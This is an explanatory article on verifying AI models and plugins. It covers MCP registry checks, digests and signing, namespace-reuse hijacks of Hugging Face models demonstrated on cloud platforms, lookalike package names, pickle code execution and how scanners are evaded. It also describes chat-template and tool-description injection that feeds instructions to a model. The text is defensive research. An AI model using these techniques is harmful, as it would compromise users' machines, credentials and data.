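# Verifying AI models and plugins: registry checks, cryptographic signing and sandboxed execution

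## How models and plugins reach an LLM application

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues the text it receives. An application built on an LLM, such as a customer-service assistant or a coding tool, also needs libraries to run the model, files that prepare its input, and plugins that let the application search, send mail or edit documents. Developers download most of these parts rather than write them. The downloads come from registries, which are public services that list components by name. The parts then run on the developers' machines, often with access to passwords and customer records. Security engineers use the term "software supply chain" for the whole path from the people who make the parts to the running application.

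*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) shows how long that chain is by combining 48 open-source projects with documented production use into one reference AI system. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which grow to 11,508 packages when indirect dependencies are included, and the stack contains roughly 392 million lines of code. Nobody reads that much code before installing it, so developers rely on narrower protections. A metadata check examines the record about a component (its name, owner, link, version or popularity) but not its files. A cryptographic signature ties exact files to whoever vouched for them. A sandbox restricts what a program can do while it runs.

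### One application, part by part

Suppose a travel agency builds an assistant that answers customers' questions, looks up the weather at their destination and e-mails them an itinerary. The agency runs the model on its own server, so its developer has to collect these parts:

| Part | Data, code or text the model obeys | Typical source |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Data | Hugging Face |
| Tokenizer and configuration | Data | Same download as the weights |
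| Chat template | Code that writes text the model obeys | Same download as the weights |
| Adapter | Data | Hugging Face |
| Libraries | Code | PyPI (Python), npm (JavaScript) |
| MCP server | Code, plus tool descriptions the model obeys | npm, PyPI or a container registry |
| Agent skill | Text the model obeys, often with code | A public repository or marketplace |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, often billions of them. Reading them reveals next to nothing about how the model will behave. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish such trained artefacts from symbolic ones, such as scripts, prompt templates and container images, whose behaviour a reader can work out from the contents. An auditor can compare two versions of a script line by line, but two versions of a set of weights differ in millions of numbers, and a reader can't interpret the differences.

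The developer will probably get the weights from someone other than the company that trained the model. Model makers typically release full-precision weights, and volunteers then produce the quantized versions that most people run, in which numbers are rounded so that the model fits in less memory. These versions are usually distributed in GGUF, a format that packs everything into a single file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest platform for open-weight models, held over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories as of April 2026. The agency therefore trusts both the model's maker and a converter it may never have heard of.

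Alongside the weights, the GGUF file contains the tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered fragments (tokens) that the model reads, and configuration values that describe the network's architecture. Both are data, but the file also contains the chat template, which is code. An application keeps a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: system for the operator's directions, user for the customer, assistant for the model. The model can only continue one long sequence of tokens, so the template converts the list into such a sequence and inserts markers where each message begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes two models fine-tuned from the same base, Mistral-7B, that use different markers; either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

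The chat template is a program, though it can be mistaken for a formatting file. Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template* explains that developers write it in Jinja, a templating language with Python-like loops and conditions. The template runs every time the application calls the model, and any sentence it adds arrives as part of the model's instructions. Fogel and colleagues distinguish between templates that run commands on the host machine and templates that insert unwelcome instructions, a distinction that also applies to plugins. In 2024 researchers disclosed a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, that let a template run commands on the host. A sandbox around the template engine prevents this, but it doesn't stop a template from inserting an unwelcome instruction, because templates are supposed to insert text.

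To get answers in its house style, the agency adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen base model. An adapter works only with the exact base it was trained on, and its behaviour on any other version is undefined. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no dependency file records this pairing and no installer enforces it, so the developer has to match the adapter to its base manually.

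Libraries are ordinary code and run with the application's permissions. Developers often ship them inside a container image, a package that bundles an application with its system libraries. An image can be built on several earlier images, in which case no single list covers everything inside it.

For weather data, the agency installs an MCP server, a program that offers tools to a language model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes how the server connects to the application, called the host in MCP. The host reads a configuration file. For a local server, the file contains a command and its arguments, and the host runs that command on the user's machine. For a remote server, the file contains only a web address, and the server's code never reaches the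 user. In both cases, the host requests the server's list of tools, each with a written description, and forwards it to the model. The model picks a tool and fills in the parameters, and the host makes the call. The model's input therefore includes the weather tool's description as well as the customer's question, and the model acts on both.

The last part is an agent skill, a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to perform a task, in this case laying out an itinerary. The scripts are ordinary code. The agent is also meant to follow the written instructions, and a virus scanner has no obvious way to tell harmful instructions from helpful ones.

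### Registries that hold files and indexes that point to them

Hugging Face, npm and PyPI store the files they list. Other registries are indexes, which hold a record of each component and a link to files hosted elsewhere. Li and Gao call the first kind centralized and the second decentralized. In the summer of 2025, they collected 67,057 MCP servers from six registries. Four of the six were indexes (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP), which accounted for 52,539 of the servers. Of those, 99.16% pointed to public GitHub repositories. An index can keep listing a server after its files are gone, and on mcp.so, 6.75% of the links to server files were dead.

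The official MCP Registry is also an index. It opened as a preview on 8 September 2025, and the launch post (Model Context Protocol, 2025) described its entries as "self-reported information" from maintainers. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* gives the example of a weather server much like the agency's, in which npm hosts the package `weather-mcp` and the registry maps "weather v1.2.0" to it. The sample record in GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* points to the files by listing the type of package registry, the package name, a version number and the way to connect. A record for a hosted server can list addresses instead, and the entry shown in Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* has separate fields for installable packages and remote servers.

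The registry ties each server name to a GitHub account or an internet domain, but it leaves code scanning to the package registries and downstream marketplaces. The registry's operators expect marketplaces to copy its records, perhaps once an hour, and applications to consult the marketplaces rather than read the registry directly. The publisher's record therefore reaches the agency's configuration file through the registry and a marketplace, while the files reach the agency's server separately, through npm. A package name and a version link the record to the files.

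### Digest, signature, attestation, sandbox

A digest is a short fingerprint that identifies a file's exact contents. A cryptographic hash function computes it from the file's bytes. SHA-256, a common choice, turns any input, from a five-letter word to 40 gigabytes of weights, into 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Changing one byte to make "Hello" produces a digest that begins 185f8db3, and the remaining characters are just as different. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, about 10⁷⁷, and nobody has published a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given digest. A developer who knows the right digest can therefore accept the file from anyone, over any connection, then compute its digest and check that the two match.

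Pinning uses this property by fixing a download to one exact digest, or to one exact commit in a source repository, instead of a name. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, an MCP record can identify a container image by a tag such as 1.0.0 or by a digest. The owner of a tag can later move the tag to different files. Many MCP configurations are looser still. Li and Gao mention the common `npx` command, which fetches the newest version from npm every time it runs if the configuration specifies "latest", so the program that runs may differ from the one the developer tried.

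A digest alone doesn't protect the agency if it copies the expected value from the download page, because an intruder who can replace the file can replace the digest as well. To address this, the publisher signs the release by listing all the files with their digests in a manifest *M* and computing *s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*M*)), where *H* is the hash function. The user checks that Verify(public key, *H*(*M*), *s*) holds, and then that each file matches its line in *M*. An intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid *s* for an altered manifest. A valid signature shows only that somebody signed the manifest, so the user also needs a verification policy, which names the keys, accounts or build systems that the user accepts for each component.

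A provenance attestation is a signed statement of how, and from what source, an artefact was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for such statements. Its *Threats & mitigations* describes an attacker who builds a package from `evilfork/my-package` instead of the expected repository, `good/my-package`, on the same build service. The user's software rejects the package because the recorded source does not match the expected one. Attestations are less useful for model weights. Someone who doubts an attestation for ordinary software can sometimes repeat the build and compare digests. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that training is not repeatable in this way, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines give different weights. The digest authenticates the weights file but cannot confirm how it was made, so the user has to trust whoever signed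 the statement.

A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts the files, network addresses, secrets and system calls a program can reach. The agency could let its weather server contact one weather service and block its access to everything else, including the mail password. These limits apply regardless of who wrote the server or whether anyone signed it. Sandboxing is far from normal on desktops, where, as Li and Gao observe, assistant programs inherit the privileges of the user who installed them.

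### Four questions, five attackers

The agency's developer has four things to find out about `weather-mcp`, and people often run them together.

- Is this the right name? A registry can confirm that an entry called `weather-mcp` exists. Whether the colleague who recommended it meant that entry or one called `mcp-weather` is a matter for the colleague.
- Is this the right publisher? Control of an account or a domain is evidence here, provided the developer knows which account or domain to expect.
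- Are these the right bytes? Digests and signatures answer this one, and answer it very well.
- Is the behaviour safe? Reading the code, scanning it and testing it all help, and a sandbox limits the damage if the answer turns out to be no.

A file that passes one check can still fail another. An impostor can validly sign their own files, and a file can match the original exactly and still be harmful.

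Attackers differ in which question they exploit, and that depends mostly on where they stand in the chain. Five positions cover the ground:

1. A lookalike publisher registers a name close to the genuine one, such as `github-mcp` for `github`, in Li and Gao's example.
2. Someone takes over an abandoned name. GitHub releases the name of a deleted account after 90 days, and a stranger who registers it inherits every old link.
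3. An intruder in storage, a mirror or the registry swaps files on their way to the user. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* cites a researcher who ran mirrors of several popular package registries and could have served malicious packages from them.
4. An intruder in the publisher's account or build pipeline releases bad files as the publisher, as when attackers planted an implant in the build platform of the software company SolarWinds.
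5. The publisher itself is malicious, like the makers of SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) groups these attackers into a single "supply-chain adversary", who can tamper with model artefacts, tokenizers, packages, plug-ins or tool manifests. It recommends defences including signed artefacts, sandboxing, dependency scanning and reproducible builds. The list is reasonable, but the single category obscures the fact that these defences work against different attackers. An intruder who swaps a file on a mirror lacks the publisher's private key, so a signature exposes the swap. Signatures are less help against someone who publishes under a lookalike name, who can sign with their own key, or against an intruder in the build pipeline, who may get the genuine build system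 to sign for them. SLSA's table has a row for lookalike names but none for abandoned ones, although a newcomer who holds the old account will satisfy any policy that checks only the account's name.

SLSA states that its controls don't directly protect against a malicious publisher. Users need some other basis for trust, such as an active community that reads the code or a company with a reputation to lose. SLSA describes the decision whether to trust a publisher as "a judgement call with no straightforward answer".

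## What a registry check examines and how attackers pass it

If the developer of `weather-mcp` wants the travel agency and others to find the server in the official MCP Registry, they follow the publishing procedure that Model Context Protocol documents. Each step shows which facts the registry examines. The procedure is stricter than the checks at the older indexes, which Li and Gao found in the summer of 2025 did not keep checking whether a link still led to the same owner.

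### Publishing a server

The work starts outside the registry. Because the registry stores no files, the developer first uploads the code to npm as an ordinary package. A command-line program called `mcp-publisher` then drafts a small text file, `server.json`, which the developer edits. This file is the record. Alice, a developer with a GitHub account of that name, might submit the following:

```json
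{
  "name": "io.github.alice/weather-server",
  "description": "Weather forecasts for any city",
  "version": "1.2.0",
  "packages": [
    {
      "registryType": "npm",
      "identifier": "weather-mcp",
      "version": "1.2.0",
      "transport": { "type": "stdio" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The `packages` entry directs an application to version 1.2.0 of `weather-mcp` on npm. The `stdio` setting means the application runs the program on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it. Alice supplies every value herself, and she could submit the same well-formed record for a program that deletes the user's files.

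Next, Alice logs in, and how she logs in determines which names she may use. The Model Context Protocol registry accepts a GitHub account or an internet domain. With her GitHub account, Alice can publish names that begin with `io.github.alice/`. If she owns example.com, she can use names that begin with `com.example`, the domain written backwards. To prove she controls the domain, she generates a key pair and publishes the public key in the domain's DNS settings or in a file at a fixed address on its website. The login program signs a timestamp with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the published key.

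This digital signature covers only a timestamp. It shows that the person logging in controls example.com at that moment, but it has no connection to the files on npm.

The registry now allows only the owners of a GitHub organisation to publish under its name. Previously, any member could publish a server under that name or overwrite an existing one. An owner who publishes with an access token must let the registry read the organisation's list of roles. The token needs no access to repositories, because the registry never reads or writes the publisher's code.

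GitLab's May 2026 advisory *CVE-2026-44428* describes a flaw in the login for automated publishing, where GitHub vouches for a build job by issuing it a token. Separate installations of the registry software accepted the same tokens, so an attacker who ran a rogue installation could take a token that a victim had presented there, replay it at another installation and publish under the victim's namespace.

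### Tying the record to a package

A proven name isn't enough, because Alice could still list Bob's popular package as her own. To prevent this, the registry looks for a marker in the package. An npm package must have an `mcpName` property in its `package.json` file that matches the server's name in the registry. Bob's package does not contain Alice's server name, so the registry rejects her record.

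The marker's location depends on the type of package. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* sets out the requirements for packages, and a separate page covers remote servers:

| Type | Evidence of ownership | Digest in the record |
|---|---|---|
| npm | `mcpName` in `package.json` | Not required |
| PyPI, NuGet | The server's name in the README, possibly in a hidden comment | Not required |
| Cargo (Rust) | The server's name in visible README text | Not required |
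| Container image | A label on the image | Optional, in place of a version tag |
| MCPB bundle | None, though the file's address must contain "mcp" | Required |
| Remote server | None | No files to compute it from |

A matching marker shows that the same people control the record and the package, or at least that they cooperate, but not that they wrote the code. If Bob's server is open source, Alice can copy it, add a few harmful lines and her own marker, and upload the result to npm under a new name. Her record will pass even if the registry runs every check correctly.

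According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, registry versions before 1.7.9 skipped the label check on a container image whenever the service hosting it answered "too many requests" (HTTP status 429). The registry then accepted the record as though the label had matched. Any logged-in publisher could use this to attach somebody else's image to a name in their own namespace. For npm, PyPI, NuGet and MCPB packages, a failed request blocked publication.

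The registry's maintainers rated the flaw Low because the attacker stays within their own namespace and users still receive the original, unaltered image, according to GitHub's *GHSA-2V5F-5R6W-P67R* (2026). That rating seems fair, and it indicates how much the label check protects, since its failure could put a false listing in the registry but did not change anyone's files.

MCPB bundles work differently from the other types. A bundle is a ready-built server packed into one file, which the publisher hosts on GitHub or GitLab release pages. The publisher computes the file's SHA-256 digest and enters it in the record as `fileSha256`. The registry requires this field but does not check it against the file. The client application does that before installation, so if the publisher enters the wrong digest, the registry accepts the record and the error appears on the user's machine.

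Remote servers get the least scrutiny because they have no package for the registry to check for a marker. Model Context Protocol explains that the registry verifies that a publisher controls the server's name, but not its address. Several publishers can list the same address, each with their own settings, and a publisher who has proved control of example.com can list an address on an unrelated domain. A user who picks `com.example/weather` may therefore connect to someone else's machine. Whoever runs that machine can replace the program on it without changing the registry record.

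None of these steps checks for harmful code. Socket, a software security company, quotes a maintainer as saying that the project would defer scanning and defences against malicious tool descriptions until after the first version. Under the Model Context Protocol's moderation policy, users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers will remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but they won't remove a server merely for having security vulnerabilities. A marketplace that copies the record can add its own scans but doesn't have to.

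### What the checks achieve

Matching a name against a marker takes only a few lines of text, so the registry can do it for every submission, including those from hobbyists who would never set up a signing key. A scanner would have to download and analyse each package, and someone would have to deal with its false alarms.

They also stop plain impersonation, because a stranger cannot publish under `io.github.github/` or `com.microsoft/` without taking over the account or the domain, or finding a flaw in the login. A developer who already knows the publisher's account can therefore use the name to check whether a listing comes from the right publisher. The Model Context Protocol's terms of service also forbid listings that falsely imply affiliation with a third party. An impostor can ignore the terms, but they give the maintainers a reason to remove the listing without having to prove the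 code harmful.

Anyone can report a server that contains malicious code or impersonates a legitimate service. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol registry can then denylist the entry, normally by setting its status to "deleted". The metadata stays readable through the registry's programming interface, so marketplaces can find the entry and remove their copies. Investigators can also use this history. Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a publisher cannot change a published version's metadata or withdraw a server, which makes it harder for an attacker to remove evidence after being caught.

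Removing a server from the registry has limited reach, though. The package stays on npm until npm removes it, so the registry asks people to report a malicious server to the package registry as well. Marketplaces may choose to drop their copies when they next update. A travel agency that installed the server last month still has it, and nothing in the procedure notifies the agency.

### The record and the bytes

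The main weakness of a metadata check is that it examines a record when a package is published, while the user runs files downloaded afterward. At publication, the registry confirms that Alice controls the name and that the package bears her marker. When the agency's server later downloads the package from npm, it runs whatever files arrive. The check doesn't examine the contents of those files, so its result would have been the same for any other program with the same name and marker.

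With pinning, the agency would record the digest *d* = *H*(*b*₀) of the bytes *b*₀ that it tested and accept a later download *b* only if *H*(*b*) = *d*. Without *d*, the agency has to assume that Alice still controls her accounts, that npm still serves the same files under that name and version, and that nobody changed them on the way. Each assumption is usually true, but the registry's check at *t*₀ does not establish that any of them holds at *t*₁.

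How easily code can change after a registry check depends on what the registry record points to. An exact npm version is unlikely to change, because npm doesn't let publishers overwrite a published version, but this protection lasts only as long as npm enforces the rule. Container tags and configurations that specify "latest" can later resolve to different code, and a remote address has no fixed contents.

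Listing a digest for every file in the registry helps against some intruders but not against one who controls the registry. Such an intruder can change the record to point to a malicious bundle *b*′, compute *d*′ = *H*(*b*′) and enter that value as `fileSha256`. The client then downloads *b*′, computes its digest and finds a match, because the intruder supplied both the bundle and the listed digest. The rule that published metadata cannot change does not prevent this, because the registry itself enforces that rule. A marketplace that kept an earlier copy of the record could detect the change, but only if someone compared the two versions.

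A listed digest protects against an intruder who can change the file but not the record. If someone swaps the bundle on Alice's release page, the client computes a digest that differs from the one stored in the MCP Registry and refuses to install the bundle. But if Alice logs in to the registry through GitHub, an intruder who has taken over her GitHub account can replace the bundle and then publish a new version of the record with a matching digest.

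The expected digest therefore has to reach the user by a route the intruder does not control. The agency can save the digest from an earlier download, or get one in a manifest signed with a key the intruder lacks. Saving the digest is simple and works today, but it doesn't show whether the first download was harmless, and it blocks every update until the developer has looked at the new version and recorded its digest.

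### Names that outlive their owners

An attacker can exploit the gap between *t*₀ and *t*₁ by registering an abandoned name, without breaking into anything. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and its own name, as in AIOrg/Translator_v1, and programs fetch the model by that pair. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when an author deletes their account, anyone can register the author name. They distinguish two ways a name can become vacant.

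When an author deletes their registry account, their models are deleted too. A program that requests one of those models then gets an HTTP 404 ("not found") error and stops working. If an attacker registers the same author name and uploads a model under the old model name, the program loads that model and works again. Its developer may be relieved that the error is gone and not investigate why.

In the second case, the author transfers the models to another account before deleting the old one, perhaps because another company has bought the business. Hugging Face then answers requests for the old name with a redirect (status 307) to the new location. Existing programs keep running, so nobody has a reason to update the old name in their code. Once an attacker registers the old author name and recreates the model, the redirect stops working and programs receive the attacker's model instead.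 This case is more dangerous than the first because there is no outage to alert anyone.

Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two cloud platforms. The first was Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running models, whose Model Garden lets customers deploy models from Hugging Face in a few steps. A green tick beside a model means Google has verified that it can be deployed. The researchers looked up each listed model's author on Hugging Face and found several models with a tick whose authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the vacant names and uploaded a model under the original model name. Some model files can run code as they load, and theirs contained code that opened a connection back to the researchers' servers.

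When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained a command line in the dedicated container that served it, which had limited scope inside Google's cloud. The experiment therefore showed that an attacker could control a single deployment and whatever passes through it, but not Google's systems or the customer's whole account. The tick was accurate in that the substitute did deploy, but a customer could easily mistake it for a judgement about the model's origin or safety.

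The second platform was Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent. Its catalogue also contained several models from Hugging Face with vacant author names, and the researchers used the same method to get a command line. This gave them the permissions of the Azure endpoint, the service through which the customer's applications reach the model. They describe this as an initial access point into the customer's Azure environment. What an intruder could do from there would depend on the permissions the customer had given the endpoint. The researchers removed their backdoors from both models after the demonstrations.

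Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google has since run daily scans for models whose authors have disappeared and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents customers from deploying them. Saraf and Balassiano also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, and wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

The daily scan is an improvement, but it is still a metadata check. As the researchers describe it, the scan looks for missing authors. If an attacker registers a vacant name between two scans, the author exists again and the scan may find nothing to flag. To catch this, Google would have to record something more durable than the name, such as the account's internal number or the digests of the files it first verified.

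The problem extends beyond cloud catalogues. Saraf and Balassiano searched GitHub for code that fetches models from Hugging Face, extracted the model names and checked whether the authors' accounts still existed. They found thousands of repositories, including well-known projects, that referred to names an attacker could claim. Some of the names were default settings, which a user might never see. Google's data science platform, Kaggle, which offers thousands of models from Hugging Face, also listed several with names an attacker could claim, so a person could receive an attacker's model without visiting Hugging Face.

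The post gives no exact counts, however, and reports no case of a criminal using the method. The evidence shows that the attack works and that many programs are exposed to it, but not how often anyone has carried it out.

Pinning a model to one exact commit prevents this substitution. Developers who use Hugging Face's Transformers library can do this by setting `revision` to the commit's identifier. The identifier is a hash that depends on the repository's contents, so an attacker who recreates the repository cannot give a different model the same identifier, and the download fails. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend that companies scan important models and copy them to storage they control, which removes the dependence on Hugging Face's names.

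The MCP Registry seems likely to have the same problem, even though its login checks verify who controls a name now. A person who logs in through GitHub as `alice` may publish under `io.github.alice/`. The published login rules don't distinguish the Alice who registered the name in 2025 from a stranger who took it over after she deleted her account. The stranger could upload a new package with the right marker and publish it as the next version of her server. An attacker could do the same with a lapsed domain. The registry would correctly confirm that the publisher controls the name, but users could wrongly conclude that the new version came from the original publisher.

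### Abandoned names in MCP registries

Li and Gao measured how common vacant names are among MCP servers. They chose five registries from a directory of 27 that were large, displayed all their servers and let users submit new ones: the four indexes and Smithery, which hosts files. They also searched npm for packages with "mcp" in the name and kept those that depend on a known MCP development kit. For the four indexes, a program collected every listing and checked whether its link still worked.

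The researchers then separated the dead links from the working ones. For each of the 1,379 dead links, they checked whether the GitHub account still existed. In 212 cases (15.4%), it did not, so an attacker could register the account name, recreate the repository and appear in the index as the original maintainer.

When a developer renames a GitHub account, the old name becomes available to others, but links to the old address still work because GitHub redirects them. Li and Gao found 304 listings that depended on such a redirect. If an attacker claims the old account name and recreates the repository, GitHub ends the redirect and the listing leads to the attacker's code. This is similar to the problem with transferred models on Hugging Face.

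| Index | Listings with a vacant account | Of these, working redirects | Of these, dead links |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp.so | 209 | 98 | 111 |
| MCP Store | 160 | 155 | 5 |
| MCP Market | 145 | 50 | 95 |
| Pulse MCP | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **All four** | **516** | **304** | **212** |

The 516 listings are about 1% of the 52,539 in the four indexes. Pulse MCP had only two of them, while mcp.so had 209, so an index can avoid most such listings. In 139 of the redirect cases, someone had also submitted a server of the same name under the account's new name. For example, MCP Market listed two servers called Share, one linked to the developer's old account and the other to the new one. Users have no obvious way to tell that the one linked to the old account is the risky one.

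Li and Gao inferred that an account was available when GitHub's interface answered 404, but they did not register any accounts to confirm it. Some of the names may not have been open yet because of GitHub's 90-day wait. Some listings pointed to the same repository, so the number of distinct servers at risk is probably lower than 516. They counted opportunities and did not establish that an attacker had taken any of them. The data also predate the official MCP Registry, so they do not show how many vacant names it contains.

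Li and Gao also found that some listings exposed a more direct way to take over a server. The index mcp.so displayed configuration examples written by server owners, some of whom had pasted in their own GitHub access tokens. Among 5,659 configurations, Li and Gao found nine tokens, five of which still worked in July 2025. Such a token can give an attacker write access to the owner's public repositories. The attacker can then alter the real server in place, leaving its name, owner and link correct. After notifying mcp.so, Li and Gao repeated the collection and found one token, which had expired.

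They built a tool called MCPInspect to screen servers before installation. It first checks whether the server's link works, whether its GitHub account still exists and whether the repository contains anything, then downloads the code for analysis. Checking ownership just before installation is better than relying on a check from months earlier, because it shortens the time between *t*₀ and *t*₁. But MCPInspect has the same blind spot as Google's daily scan. It can warn about a vacant account, but once an attacker has claimed the account, the link works, the account exists and the repository has files in it, so detection depends on the code analysis.

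### Lookalikes

Instead of taking a vacant name, an attacker can register one similar to a genuine package's. Traditional typosquatting relies on spelling mistakes. Li and Gao describe a variant on npm called affix-squatting, in which the attacker adds a plausible word to a genuine name. Developers commonly mark their MCP servers with `-mcp`, `-mcp-server` or `mcp-`, and npm enforces no convention. If the genuine package is `package-mcp`, then `package-mcp-server` looks like the same product, perhaps even the more official version.

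Researchers grouped the MCP packages on npm that had the same base name but different affixes, and excluded groups in which one developer maintained everything. Of the 408 groups they identified, 80.6% had packages from different maintainers. This shows that names are easy to confuse, but it isn't evidence of malice, since two people who independently write a server for the same service will naturally choose similar names. But a user who remembers only the base name has to guess which package to install, and an attacker's package would be hard to pick out among so many legitimate ones.

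Registry checks do little to stop an impostor with a lookalike domain, because everything the registry verifies is true. In the MCP Registry, the impostor can prove control of the domain, publish a package with the required marker and get listed. The server's name includes the full namespace, so users can spot the difference if they know the correct namespace and read closely.

Model repositories have the same weakness, and users' habits make it worse. Volunteers publish so many converted models that an unfamiliar author name beside a famous model name seems normal. People may look at download counts instead, but these are also metadata, and an attacker can inflate them with a script that repeatedly requests the file.

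## Model files that run code when loaded

A lookalike or substituted model may do harm before the user asks it a question, as Saraf and Balassiano's test on Vertex AI showed. Loading some file formats only copies numbers into memory. Other formats contain instructions that the user's machine carries out, and some repositories include program code that the loading library runs.

### Pickle

Python programs often save objects with the built-in pickle module. An object can contain other objects of almost any type, so pickle writes a list of instructions for rebuilding it. When somebody loads the file, a small interpreter called the pickle machine carries out the instructions, keeping intermediate results on a stack. Some instructions put a number or a piece of text on the stack. Others import a Python function by name, or take a function and its arguments off the stack, call the function and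 put the result back.

Models need such calls. A library function has to build each tensor, the grid of numbers that holds part of the weights, and the file names that function. An attacker can name a different one:

| Instruction | Ordinary model | Malicious model |
|---|---|---|
| Import a function by name | The library's tensor builder | A function that runs system commands |
| Put its arguments on the stack | Size and location of the numbers | The command |
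| Call the function | Builds a tensor | Runs the command |

The pickle machine processes both columns the same way. The harmful call can sit among the instructions for a working model, so the user may notice nothing wrong. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) added harmful instructions to popular models and kept only those that still loaded without errors.

Security researchers have warned about this since at least 2011, but PyTorch, the main library for developing models, adopted pickle in 2018 and much of the field followed. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. In the newest count, *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle-based models in only 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 (929 of 10,023).

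The later study left out every repository created before July 2025, so these figures don't show a fall from 44.9% to 9.3%, but they do suggest that new projects use pickle less. Old files remain in use, and publishers who convert a model to a safer format often leave the pickle version beside it. Volunteers who fine-tune a model released in a safe format sometimes add a pickle file to record the training settings.

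### Code shipped beside the weights

The second route doesn't involve pickle and instead uses Python files stored in the model's repository. The loading library can build a standard network from a configuration file because it already has the code. A researcher who invents a new kind of layer has to supply Python code for it, or every user would have to write that code themselves. Hugging Face's Transformers library can download these files and run them during loading if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The code then has the same access to the machine as any other Python program the user runs.

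Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, collected around 45,000 repositories with custom code from Hugging Face and four other hubs. One example is DeepSeek-R1, a language model whose repository defines its configuration in Python. If the instructions for such a well-known model include the flag that allows custom code to run, users have little reason to object when an unknown publisher asks for the same flag.

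As with any other package, an attacker can distribute harmful loading code through a copied model or a hijacked account. Siddiq and colleagues also describe an attacker who alters the copy in the user's local cache. This leaves the original repository unchanged, and the altered code can run each time the user loads the model, even offline.

### How scanners work

Scanners look for harmful files before users load them. A static scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without executing them and compares the names of the functions the file would import with a list. ModelScan uses a denylist of dangerous functions. Fickling uses an allowlist of safe ones and flags everything else. PickleScan uses both and leaves functions on neither list for the user to judge. ModelTracer, a dynamic scanner, loads the file and monitors the program's requests to the operating system. Because this runs any code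 in the suspect file, it is best done in isolation.

Hugging Face runs the antivirus program ClamAV on every uploaded file and its own version of PickleScan on pickle files, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). It also uses scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog, and Pradhan and colleagues add VirusTotal to the list. The results appear on the model's page.

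Qin and colleagues looked up Hugging Face's pickle-scan results for the files in their sample. Of the 8,859 files with a valid result, 5,840 had the label "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that use `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Attackers also use `getattr`, so a scanner that checks only for the function's name cannot distinguish malicious uses from harmless ones. Another 685 pickle files had no valid result, including one from IBM with 2.6 million monthly downloads. These also turned out to be harmless.

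False alarms on this scale make a scanner hard to use. In the same study, the open-source PickleScan flagged 177 of the 697 harmless files it could scan, or 25.4%. If one pickle file in a thousand were malicious and the scanner caught every one, users would still see about 254 false alarms for each malicious file detected. Fickling flagged 99.6% of the harmless files it scanned, because its default allowlist contains only a few built-in functions and almost every model needs more than those.

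A longer allowlist would help, but machine-learning libraries keep adding functions, and somebody would have to review each one. A denylist would have to include every function that an attacker could use, which is hard because thousands of Python functions call the few that are dangerous in themselves.

### Getting past the lists

In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested how much the lists leave out, using four scanners: the open-source PickleScan and ModelScan, Hugging Face's pickle scanner and Protect AI's online service.

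The researchers first tested whether scanners would find the pickle instructions at all. A model file may be an archive with a compressed file inside it, and the scanner has to unpack it the way the loading library does. The researchers found 22 routes to pickle in five libraries (NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NVIDIA's NeMo). At the end of each route they placed the most obvious payload they could, a direct call to a function on every denylist. All four scanners missed 19 of the 22. One of those routes uses an old archive format that PyTorch can still load but no longer saves models in.

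The researchers also built files that crash scanners but still load normally. For instance, the scanners use Python's standard zip library, which fails on some malformed archives that PyTorch's own zip reader accepts. Seven of nine such techniques defeated all four scanners.

Last, the team tested the denylists themselves by searching Python's built-in libraries and three common packages for functions that pass their arguments on to something dangerous. A program narrowed the candidates, and a language model then wrote and corrected the attacks. With some manual work, this produced 133 usable functions. Protect AI's scanner did best but missed 89% of them, and the other three scanners missed nearly all.

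Protect AI acknowledged some of the reports, upgraded its online scanner and paid the researchers $6,000. More than 40 reports were still awaiting review when the researchers published. Later tests suggest that the open-source tools have improved little. Pradhan and colleagues ran newer versions on 57 models built with these functions. PickleScan flagged seven and ModelScan flagged none. In 2026, Qin and colleagues ran the latest versions of PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling on seven files that hide pickle behind unusual routes, and none of the tools managed to scan any of the files. A failed scan should at least make a user suspicious, but a hub loses that advantage if it leaves unscanned files available for download.

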